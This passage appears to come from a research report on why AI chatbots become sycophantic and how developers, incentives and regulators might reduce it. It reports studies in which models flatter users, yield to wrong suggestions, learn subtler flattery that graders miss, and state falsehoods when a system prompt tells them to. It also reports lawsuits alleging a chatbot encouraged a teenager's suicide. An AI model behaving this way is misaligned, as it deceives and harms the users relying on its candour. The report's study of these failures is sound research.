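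Developers can also add training examples in which the user gives an opinion and the correct answer doesn't depend on it. Jerry Wei and colleagues wrote questions of this kind. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports that fine-tuning four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM on such examples reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on questions about language-processing research, the same subject as the examples. The fine-tuning did not help on political or philosophical questions.

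Reusing old training examples can make a newer model worse. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on unbiased answers that the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. Gemini's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 90% to 66%, and it became slightly more likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion.

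### Correcting the reward

At the preference stage, a developer can correct the ratings or the scores that the reward model derives from them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing and reweighting preference data, and checking the rubrics that automated judges use. Most remedies that researchers have tested correct only the scores.

Papadatos and Freedman used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. They trained it on a reward model's activity to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. The probe gives each answer $t$ a sycophancy score $S(t)$, which they subtracted from the original reward $R(t)$:

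$$\hat{R}(t) = R(t) - \lambda\, S(t)$$

The researchers chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much between answers as the original reward did. Another model then commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. For each poem, the researchers drew up to 32 comments and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely under the original reward and less closely under the corrected one. The researchers did not use the corrected reward to train a model, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

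In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues work out how large such a penalty has to be. They ask for the smallest correction that stops preference training from making the model agree with false beliefs more often than it did at the start. As before, $p$ is the starting rate of agreement, $\beta$ is the strength of optimization, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing answer multiplies its weight by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so the rate after training is

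$$p_{\text{after}} = \frac{p\, m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda}}{p\, m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} + (1-p)\, m_0}$$

This equals $p$ exactly when $m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0$. If training would have raised the rate, the required penalty is therefore $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$. If it would not have, no penalty is needed:

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

"Smallest" here means that the resulting model stays as close as possible to the one ordinary preference training would produce, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty multiplies the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so it changes how often the model agrees but not the relative probabilities among agreeing answers or among corrections. Any other way of reaching the same rate of agreement would change those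 relative probabilities too, and so move the model further from the one ordinary preference training would produce.

In the earlier example, corrections scored 0, the charming tenth of agreeing answers scored 4, and the other agreeing answers scored −1. At strength 0.1 the formula gives no penalty, because training already reduces agreement slightly. At strength 1 it gives a penalty of 1.76, which brings agreement back from 71% to the starting 30%. But about 94% of the agreeing answers are now charming, up from 10%, so the model's flattery may be more persuasive than it was before training.

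The penalty can't remove sycophancy that the starting model already has, because it is calculated to keep sycophancy at the starting rate. If an instruction-tuned model endorses 90% of users' mistakes and preference training leaves that figure unchanged, the formula gives a penalty of zero. A developer could choose a larger penalty. At strength 1, another 2.1 units would reduce agreement from 30% to 5%. But the result would depend more on the program that detects agreement, and on knowing which of the users' beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make errors that training can exploit, especially when the model agrees through selective framing. They have not tested their penalty in training.

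A 2026 successor to the probe method shows how hard it is to isolate sycophancy. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied five open reward models. Instead of subtracting a score, they found the direction $\mathbf{p}$ in a reward model's internal activity $\mathbf{h}$ that corresponds to a bias, and removed it:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

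This reduced biases about the length of answers, expressions of uncertainty and the order of options, with little loss of general accuracy. It did not work well for sycophancy, because the researchers could not reduce agreement with users' mistakes without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Users are often right, so the activity that signals agreement probably also carries information about whether an answer is correct.

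Still, some reward models distinguish correct user answers from incorrect ones much better than others do. On questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself, Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured the user's answer 24% of the time when the user was wrong and 96% when the user was right. For a reward model from the Allen Institute, the figures were 58% and nearly 100%. Better training may therefore teach a reward model to make this distinction, which removing a direction afterwards can't do.

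Researchers have had more success with artificial biases. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes training data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers. When the phrase no longer signaled a correct answer, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47% in the worst case, about the same as chance. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) presents a correction that made reward models more accurate on a similar test with flattering but wrong answers. But agreement in real conversations is much harder to separate from the quality of an answer than a stock phrase is.

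### Giving the same answer whatever the user thinks

Consistency training uses the model's own answers as examples. The developer records the model's answer to a plain question, adds a sentence to the question such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trains the model to answer as it did without the sentence. The developer does not need to know the correct answer. Irpan and colleagues introduced a second version, which trains the model to keep its internal activity the same over the text that the two prompts share.

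Researchers trained the models on three sets of questions and tested them on MMLU. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, in percent.

| Model | Before | Consistent answers | Consistent activity | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
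| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

Both kinds of consistency training changed ordinary MMLU accuracy by less than three points. DPO, which trained models to prefer the answer they gave without the hint over the one they gave with it, worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. A method that works on a small open model may therefore fail on a commercial one.

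Even with the best method, Gemini chose the user's wrong option on 11% of questions. If its ordinary mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose that option only about 4% of the time without the user's suggestion, so most of the 11% is probably sycophancy. The training and test prompts used the same kind of hint, so the results don't show whether the models would resist a user's objection to their answer or stop praising bad plans.

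### Overcorrection

Consistency training teaches models to ignore the user's view, but users sometimes provide good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that learn to resist pressure also become worse at accepting corrections. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the next message contained a reference note supporting the right one. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

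The researchers used DPO to train four open models to resist pressure, accept evidence, or do both. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The goal is for the model to give in to pressure less often and accept evidence more often.

| Questions | Giving in, after resistance training | Accepting evidence, after resistance training | Giving in, after training on both | Accepting evidence, after training on both |
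|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On the fact-checking questions, a developer who measured only resistance to pressure would have considered the training a success, although the model lost even more of its willingness to accept evidence. Similar trade-offs occurred on three of the four datasets for both Llama models and for Gemma. Resistance training made Qwen3, which had seldom given in before, give in more often on all four datasets.

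Llama improved in both respects on obscure facts, so overcorrection is not inevitable. Training on both goals improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but at least one behaviour still got worse in the other 7. Ma and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off when they fine-tuned models on good answers alone, as Wei's group had done.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) proposes splitting the reward into separate terms, each penalising one kind of failure, such as dropping a correct answer under pressure or ignoring evidence. It reports promising results for claims of authority but describes them as a case study, not a general cure.

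Training can also reduce sycophancy by making a model's answers useless. In one run from *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a small model's sycophancy on 100 true-or-false questions fell from 24% to zero, but its accuracy fell to 49%. A model that gave the same answer to every question would do about as well. When the same trained model was given a different prompt, its sycophancy was 47%, up from 23% before training.

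### Feedback after the consequences

All these methods use judgments made as soon as the model answers. But someone who enjoyed hearing that a quarrel was the other person's fault may regret the advice a month later. *Position* therefore proposes training on delayed outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or have made progress toward a goal. It suggests that companies offer this as an optional mode, where users can ask the assistant to carry out requests, think a problem through with them, or challenge them like a coach.

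The proposal has not been tested in an experiment, and its authors acknowledge that delayed feedback is hard to use. Few users will answer a follow-up question, and what happens to them depends on much more than one conversation. Suppose, hypothetically, that candid answers raise the share of users who are content with their decision a month later from 50% to 55%. A company would need about 1,600 follow-up replies for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. By the same standard, about 240 immediate comparisons would be enough to detect a preference for agreement as strong as the 59% in HH-RLHF.

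Delayed feedback helps only if users find out that the advice was bad, and a user who falls out with a friend after following bad advice may blame the friend rather than the advice. The user's regret also wouldn't measure the harm to the friend, which is why *Position* also calls for limits on harm to other people.

### Adjusting internal activity

Developers can also try to reduce sycophancy without retraining the model. In steering, they find the direction in the model's internal activations that distinguishes sycophantic answers from others, and subtract it as the model writes. When Yang and colleagues did this on 20 prompts containing misguided beliefs, OLMo 3's average sycophancy score fell from 27 to 16 out of 100, with only a small loss of coherence. The scores for Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 fell by 5 or 6 points, but with so few prompts, those drops could be due to chance.

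Steering doesn't always work as expected. According to Papadatos and Freedman, Nina Rimsky and colleagues found that both subtracting and adding a sycophancy direction made Llama 2 less sycophantic. The effect also carried over poorly to open-ended questions.

Ma and colleagues found a likely reason for overcorrection. Many of the neurons and attention heads (the parts that carry information between words) that contribute to a model giving in under pressure also contribute to it accepting evidence, and the steering directions for the two behaviors partly overlap. Removing this overlap before steering made the method somewhat more selective, but only in some models.

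The influence of a user's opinion is also spread across the network's layers. Irpan and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a question with a wrong suggestion, but replaced the model's internal activity with its activity on the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing the activity in only one layer raised the rate from 49% to 65%. A developer who adjusts a single layer will probably leave much of the influence in place.

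### What companies achieved

For GPT-5, OpenAI went beyond changing the system prompt, which it describes as easy but less effective than further training. It had responses to realistic conversations scored for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. After this training, sycophancy fell by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters, as described earlier. The reasoning version of GPT-5 was slightly less sycophantic than the main model on OpenAI's fixed test (0.040 against 0.052).

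These are large reductions, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 on much the same kind of score it used to report them. A model trained this way may learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the grader detects. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that penalising obvious sycophancy could eventually teach models a subtler kind that users don't notice, though it still counts the immediate change as a large improvement.

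Anthropic reports similar progress. According to the fact-checking page *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), the company found that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that sycophancy was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common.

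Reducing sycophancy toward users does not necessarily reduce related behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to state falsehoods it judged fairly harmless when a system prompt instructed it to. Businesses that build products on Claude usually write those prompts, so a model could resist flattering users and still defer too much to the businesses paying for it.

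The closest equivalent for Google is an experiment by Irpan and colleagues, in which consistency training reduced how often Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted wrong suggestions, from 14% to 11%. They did not report on a released product. A later product, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest failure rate in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests.

None of these reports gives a figure for how much user satisfaction the company lost by reducing sycophancy. After users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI added touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". In an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If those tests were sound, OpenAI could restore some warmth without increasing sycophancy, and part of the coldness had been an avoidable side effect.

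### Were priorities or methods the limit?

If companies already had adequate methods but gave sycophancy a low priority, sycophancy should fall quickly once they target it. OpenAI's experience fits this explanation. In April 2025 the company had no launch test for sycophancy. By August it had a measure, had used it in training, and reported a reduction of about two-thirds. Scoring answers and adding the score to the reward is fairly simple, and OpenAI could probably have done it earlier.

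The comparison isn't a clean test, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and OpenAI did not say what it gave up to reduce sycophancy. Sycophancy can also be a low priority for non-commercial reasons. Researchers at a non-profit can neglect a problem because nobody has measured it.

Other evidence suggests that the methods were inadequate. GPT-5 was fairly direct with advice in ELEPHANT but the worst at challenging unfounded assumptions, and it was still often sycophantic in Kirgis and colleagues' tests of long conversations about delusions. These results could also mean that OpenAI mainly tried to reduce the obvious flattery that had embarrassed it.

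Academic experiments help to separate these explanations, because the researchers had no customers to keep and wanted to succeed. Ma and colleagues trained for both resistance to pressure and openness to evidence, but failed to improve both in 7 of 16 cases. Fein and colleagues could not cleanly remove the bias from reward models even though they knew what they were looking for. Priorities alone therefore can't explain the failures, although the same difficulties may be smaller for large companies, which have more data and computing power.

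Companies' priorities were probably the main limit on reducing blatant flattery, while training methods probably still limit how well a model can distinguish a baseless objection from a good one. Crude methods also make the commercial problem worse. If training a model to be candid also makes it colder or more stubborn, a company may lose even users who don't want flattery. A more selective method would reduce that loss and give the company less reason to tolerate sycophancy.

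## Changes to companies' incentives

There is some evidence that outside pressure changes how companies train, test and launch their models, but much less evidence that it makes the models less sycophantic.

### Subscriptions

In August 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, argued that OpenAI had no particular reason to maximise the time people spend with its product. He said in Heath's *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that ChatGPT is free and people who like it subscribe. In another interview that month, *Nick Turley* on Lenny's Podcast, he cited a saying usually credited to the investor Charlie Munger, "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome". He added that when ChatGPT behaves badly, OpenAI regards it as a bug, not the design.

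This argument holds for time spent in conversation. A subscriber on the $20 plan pays the same however long they talk, and OpenAI pays for the computing power behind every reply, so flattery that only made conversations longer would lose the company money.

But a subscription stops earning when the customer cancels. On Lenny's Podcast, Turley said of retention that it "is actually the thing we look at". If a share $r$ of subscribers renews each month, the average subscriber makes

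$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

monthly payments. Suppose that 90% renew. The average subscriber then pays 10 times, or $200 in all. If flattery raised renewals to 91%, the average would rise to about 11 payments, or $222. The company would earn 11% more from each new subscriber without adding a minute to anyone's conversations.

Retention can also influence how a company trains its model. Turley estimated that about a third of the improvement in ChatGPT's retention came from work on the model itself, including its personality. Much of that work was unrelated to flattery, since it also made the model better at tasks such as writing and coding. But a company that believes personality helps keep customers has a reason to train its model to have the personality that retains the most customers.

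Turley's best defence is that he was talking about the long run. He said OpenAI is happy if people are still using ChatGPT after three months, and users may tire of a sycophantic chatbot before then. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly chatbots lost much of their appeal within a month. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, the sycophantic chatbot kept its appeal, so testing for longer doesn't necessarily favour candid chatbots. OpenAI also used shorter-term measures. In April 2025 its product team was tracking whether users returned daily, and the memo linked to Turley's "Code Orange" that October set a target for daily users.

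The GPT-4o update is the clearest evidence that relying on subscriptions is not enough to prevent sycophancy. ChatGPT carried no advertising in April 2025, when OpenAI launched the update. We can't tell whether a company funded by advertising would have done worse.

OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers after GPT-5 replaced it also poses a problem for Turley's argument. He told Heath that usage was growing well. He explained the decision by saying that a good product has to serve its most devoted users as well as the average one, and that decisions based on short-term metrics can ruin a product. That may be good product management, but it also means that a vocal group of subscribers could win back a more sycophantic model when overall usage gave OpenAI no reason to restore it.

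### Advertising

Turley told Heath that there was "no other angle" to OpenAI's business model, but a year later the company was also earning money from advertising. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that ChatGPT's advertising had reached an annualised $1 billion in revenue less than 200 days after launch. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) put the figure at $3 billion by early December, although this followed a Cyber Monday spike and the figure had been $2 billion before the holidays.

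Advertising could distort answers in two ways. The model might favour advertisers' products, or the company might try to get people to use the chatbot more so that it can show them more ads. Only the second gives a company a reason to flatter its users.

OpenAI's safeguards deal mostly with advertisers' influence on answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system that searches for ads matching the conversation and uses its own language model to nominate candidates. This separation makes such influence harder, but OpenAI still earns more when people come back. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model that a company had trained to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI promises that advertising doesn't affect answers, but outsiders can't inspect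 the training rewards.

The company has also promised not to optimise for time spent, which MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* calls a notable departure from most platforms that carry ads. The promise is useful, but it covers only one measure of engagement. One of Chai's reward models barely lengthened conversations but brought many more users back a month later. A company could train on a signal like that and still truthfully say that it was not optimising for time spent.

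For now, the advertising incentive is probably weaker per user than the subscription incentive. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so $3 billion a year in ad revenue comes to less than $3 each, compared with $240 from someone who pays $20 a month. The average understates what OpenAI earns from people who see ads, because it includes subscribers and users in countries where ads arrived late. But advertising means that some extra messages from people who will never subscribe now earn money, when they used to be mainly a cost.

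Conlon and Schwardmann's survey shows no rise in sycophancy that advertising might explain, but it covered only the API, which carries no ads.

### Business contracts

When an employer buys a chatbot for its staff, the person who pays and the person the chatbot flatters are often different people. This should weaken the developer's incentive to make the chatbot sycophantic, because the employer loses money if the chatbot approves a bad contract or a faulty design. The benefit disappears if the employer decides whether to renew by asking employees how much they like the chatbot.

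API customers usually pay by the amount of text a model processes, so the seller earns more from longer answers and extra turns. This pricing gives a company more reason to prolong a conversation than a flat subscription does. Kirgis and colleagues tested the API and found little sign that selling to businesses produces more candid models.

### Letting behaviour block a launch

After the failed review of April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and the company had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Under the new policy, someone must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. OpenAI committed to blocking a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when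 metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to consider an opt-in trial in which users could give direct feedback.

This is the most direct of the internal remedies because it addresses the decision that went wrong. An expert who thinks a model "feels off" no longer needs a number that outweighs the A/B test. But the people who approve the launch must still be willing to disappoint the people responsible for growth, and OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would be too much.

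Some evidence suggests that the policy had an effect. Turley said on Lenny's Podcast that OpenAI now measured sycophancy with every release, and the company used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5. So the April failure changed both testing and training within months. But in neither case did a bad sycophancy result stop the release of a model that users preferred, which is the situation the promise was meant for.

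A rule about new launches may not apply when a company restores an old model, even if the effect on users is much the same. This gap became apparent when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, which its own test had rated far more sycophantic than GPT-5.

Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. It also asked which benchmarks and thresholds the company used and who had authorised the April update. Without knowing the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how demanding a test the model passed.

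### The Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec can affect training as well as launches, because the company considers compliance with it, among other factors, when setting rewards. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

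In new Model Spec text on sycophancy, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how the user might respond if shown consequences they had overlooked or given a chance to think again. For example, it can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email. But it should not decide for the user what they really want.

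That is a sensible description of candid help, but it leaves the difficult part, judging when a warning is useful and when it is nagging, to training. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. He considers the new version similar overall to the previous one, which already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update.

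A public rule can also help people outside the company. Turley told Heath that the Spec lets people tell whether a behaviour was intentional or a bug. If ChatGPT endorses a reckless plan, critics can compare the reply with what OpenAI said it wanted, and a lawyer might argue that the company misled its customers. The Spec would then give OpenAI a legal reason to meet its own standard, if courts treat that standard as a promise rather than an aspiration.

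### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can change a launch decision by making the expected cost of harm larger than the expected gain. It can also force a company to hand over internal messages and test results, which may embarrass it whatever the verdict.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had designed it to foster dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility. Other families filed similar suits that November, and eight state attorneys general sued in October 2026. The states' claims about sycophancy are unproven, but a court may now have to examine whether OpenAI had a commercial motive for it.

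Companies' clearest responses to litigation so far have concerned children and emergencies. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued. Character.AI, which faced lawsuits from several families and pressure from regulators, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle several of the cases, avoiding a trial over whether the design was defective.

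Lawsuits follow severe harm, so a company can reduce its legal risk by recognising suicidal users and excluding children, even if its chatbot still tells adults that their business plans are brilliant. Someone who loses a friend after bad advice from a chatbot is unlikely to sue, and would have trouble proving that the advice ended the friendship.

Litigation may also discourage companies from measuring sycophancy. If a company tests a model, finds a problem and launches anyway, the test result becomes evidence against it. Courts can reduce this incentive to avoid testing by also treating the failure to run an obvious test as negligence.

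### What laws require

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, is one of the first American laws on companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must remind users known to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year on referrals to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

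None of these duties limits sycophancy. An earlier version of the bill came closer, because it would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbots more. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. New York's law on AI companions also focuses on crisis procedures and reminders that the companion is not human.

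A broader ban in the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if they materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also forbids exploiting vulnerabilities linked to age, disability or social and economic situation. Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot that learned to pick out dependent users and encourage their harmful plans, like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation, might fall under the ban. Ordinary flattery almost certainly would not, and a regulator would have to show that it changed someone's decision.

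In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like chatbots that dealt more directly with emotional dependence. The draft would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence, and would require them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The ban on these design goals covers the conduct described by the strong commercial explanation, in which a company chooses to make users dependent, but it does less to prevent dependence that arises as a side effect of training on what people like.

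Reminders after two or three hours limit long sessions, which a subscription company has little reason to want anyway, but they don't affect a ten-minute conversation in which a model persuades someone not to apologise.

The demands that dealt most directly with sycophancy came from dozens of US attorneys general, who wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release and audits by independent third parties. The letter was not legally binding, but the attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, so ignoring it carried some risk.

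### Published comparisons

Customers themselves could press companies to reduce sycophancy if they knew which models were sycophantic. A buyer who wants candid advice can't easily tell from one conversation, because flattery and honest praise look alike. A published comparison of models' sycophancy might therefore let a company gain customers by offering a candid model, instead of losing them to a more agreeable rival.

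The differences between models are large enough to matter. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the worst model failed more than twice as often as the best. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish sycophancy results when they release models, but each company uses its own tests, so their figures can't be compared. Georgetown Law suggests public datasets as a more transparent way to judge releases, but developers can train on them.

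It isn't known whether a sycophancy ranking has ever changed what customers buy. Companies do care about rankings, however. Meta, for example, submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena. This suggests that a sycophancy ranking could strongly motivate companies, but also that they might try to game it. Tests of sycophancy can also disagree about which model is worse, so a company that chooses its own test could advertise the one on which its model does best.

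### When the measure is incomplete

All of these levers depend on somebody being able to recognise sycophancy. Suppose a company can keep users either by praising them openly or by quietly accepting their account of events, and that each habit is worth one unit of profit. A regulator imposes a penalty $F$ whenever its test catches the company. If the test has a probability $d$ of catching a habit, the company will drop that habit only when

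$$d \times F > 1$$

If the penalty is 3 and the detection rate is 80% for open praise and 5% for quiet acceptance, the expected penalty is 2.4 for praise and 0.15 for acceptance. The company stops the praise but keeps the acceptance, and it may train for more acceptance to win back the users it lost.

The regulator could raise the penalty to 21, which would make the expected penalty for quiet acceptance just over 1. But if the test also wrongly flags 10% of justified reassurance, the expected penalty for giving it is 2.1. The company would then stop giving justified reassurance unless it was worth more than 2.1 units of profit.

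GPT-5's mixed results in ELEPHANT look a little like this kind of displacement. But the model may have started out worse at challenging assumptions than at giving direct advice, so the results don't prove that OpenAI's training moved the problem. Displacement into the subtler forms of deference that Ye and colleagues catalogued would be especially hard to detect, because researchers have rarely studied them.

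Even a perfect test for sycophancy would not help a company that doesn't know how to remove it. Such a company can pay the penalty, accept a colder or more stubborn model, or stop offering the kinds of conversation that cause trouble. Character.AI chose the last option for teenagers. Turley told Heath that OpenAI could easily have ChatGPT refuse to give life advice, but he called this the "easy way out" because some people have no one else to talk to. A strict rule could therefore reduce sycophancy mainly by leading companies to offer less help, which would look like a success if judged only by the number of sycophantic replies.

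Companies and regulators can measure excessive negativity as well as sycophancy, as Anthropic did when it reported on Claude Sonnet 5's "wet blanket" replies. A company judged on both gains little by replacing one with the other, though it still needs graders who can tell when encouragement is justified.

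## Experiments and data that would separate the causes

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would show how much training methods and commercial incentives each contribute to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that even for preference training the evidence is mostly observational, so it is often unclear whether the reward, the algorithm or their combination is responsible. There is even less evidence about commercial incentives.

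### Where the predictions differ

Both explanations predict that chatbots flatter people, so measuring the flattery again won't separate them. The table shows where their predictions do differ.

| Evidence | If training methods matter more | If incentives matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Models built without a product | They remain very sycophantic even without text from commercial assistants | They become much less sycophantic without that text |
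| Products with different revenue | Products with similar training are similarly sycophantic | Sycophancy is higher where a return visit earns more |
| Adding user feedback to training | Companies reduce its weight once they notice the flattery | Companies notice the flattery and keep the weight because users return |
| Removing sycophancy | It is technically difficult but costs few customers | It is technically easy but costs customers |

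Existing open models can't settle the question in the first row, because the ones Yang and colleagues studied were trained partly on text from commercial assistants. In the third row, both explanations predict that user feedback makes a model more sycophantic, so the evidence that would tell the two apart is how a company responds once it finds out.

### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more factors. In this one, researchers would train six assistants from one base model, itself trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release. Three assistants would learn from people's answers to a set of requests, and three from a commercial assistant's answers to the same requests. Researchers would then reward one assistant in each group for accuracy, one for pleasing paid raters and one for predicted return visits. The rates of sycophancy below are invented.

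| Who wrote the instruction answers | Accuracy reward | Rater reward | Return-visit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| A commercial assistant | 30% | 46% | 56% |

With the accuracy reward, the commercial assistant's text adds 20 points. In the top row, rewarding rater preference instead of accuracy adds 8 points. Training causes this increase, since there are no customers. Rewarding return visits instead of rater preference adds another 7 points.

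Replacing the accuracy reward with the return-visit reward adds 15 points in the top row and 26 in the bottom row, an interaction of 11 points. In this example, the return-visit reward triples the odds of sycophancy in both rows, so there is no interaction in log-odds. The percentage-point increase is larger in the bottom row because that model was more sycophantic to begin with. If there were also an interaction in log-odds, it would mean that the assistant's text had changed how the model responds to the reward, perhaps by teaching it a kind of flattery that users especially like.

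The bottom row has a problem, because a commercial assistant's habits may already reflect its maker's incentives. Researchers could address this in a second round by having the finished assistants from the top row write the instruction answers. Comparing models trained on the accuracy-trained assistant's answers with models trained on the return-visit assistant's answers would show how far one developer's commercial aim can spread to another developer's model.

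Blank and colleagues ran a similar experiment at the preference stage. When they kept Tülu 3's prompts but took the answers from OLMo 3's two Qwen teachers, capitulation more than doubled during preference training instead of falling slightly. Six other methods that contrast good and bad answers raised capitulation at least as much as DPO did, but simple imitation did not. The six assistants should therefore all be trained with the same algorithm and equally strong optimization. Otherwise, a difference between algorithms could look like a difference between rewards.

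### Choosing the rewards and tests

The accuracy reward should grade only correctness. The reward in *Pressure, What Pressure?* also penalises agreement, but adding that penalty here would make the accuracy group a test of a remedy instead of a possible cause. Even a pure accuracy reward can't grade responses that have no correct answer, such as advice about a friendship, so models in this group may keep whatever social sycophancy they learned from instruction tuning.

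The return-visit reward is the hardest to build. Irvine and colleagues could test chatbots on an app with groups of 10,000 new users, but few universities have such an app. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than heart reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tried five user signals for its social chatbots but ended up using only two to select training examples: whether the user would continue within ten minutes, and whether the user would give a thumbs-up.

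Experiments with simulated customers would cost less than experiments with real ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to succeed in simulated sales, elections and social media, and found that better performance went along with more harmful behaviour. But a simulation can't establish that real people come back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

Researchers could test deference and capitulation by copying the method in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, which compares answers that the models held equally firmly. After the first answer, the user either objects or sends the neutral message "Please give your final answer", so researchers can subtract the changes that happen without any objection. They would need a separate test for social sycophancy. They would also need to score responses to vulnerable users separately, because standard tests missed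 the mistreatment of these users in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

This experiment would show what happens when a company trains for return visits, but not whether companies do so or whether they would stop if return visits earned them nothing. Evidence on those questions has to come from real companies whose incentives change.

### Difference-in-differences

When an outside event changes one group's incentives, researchers can compare the change in that group, $T$, with the change in an unaffected comparison group, $C$:

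$$\text{effect} = (Y_{T,\text{after}} - Y_{T,\text{before}}) - (Y_{C,\text{after}} - Y_{C,\text{before}})$$

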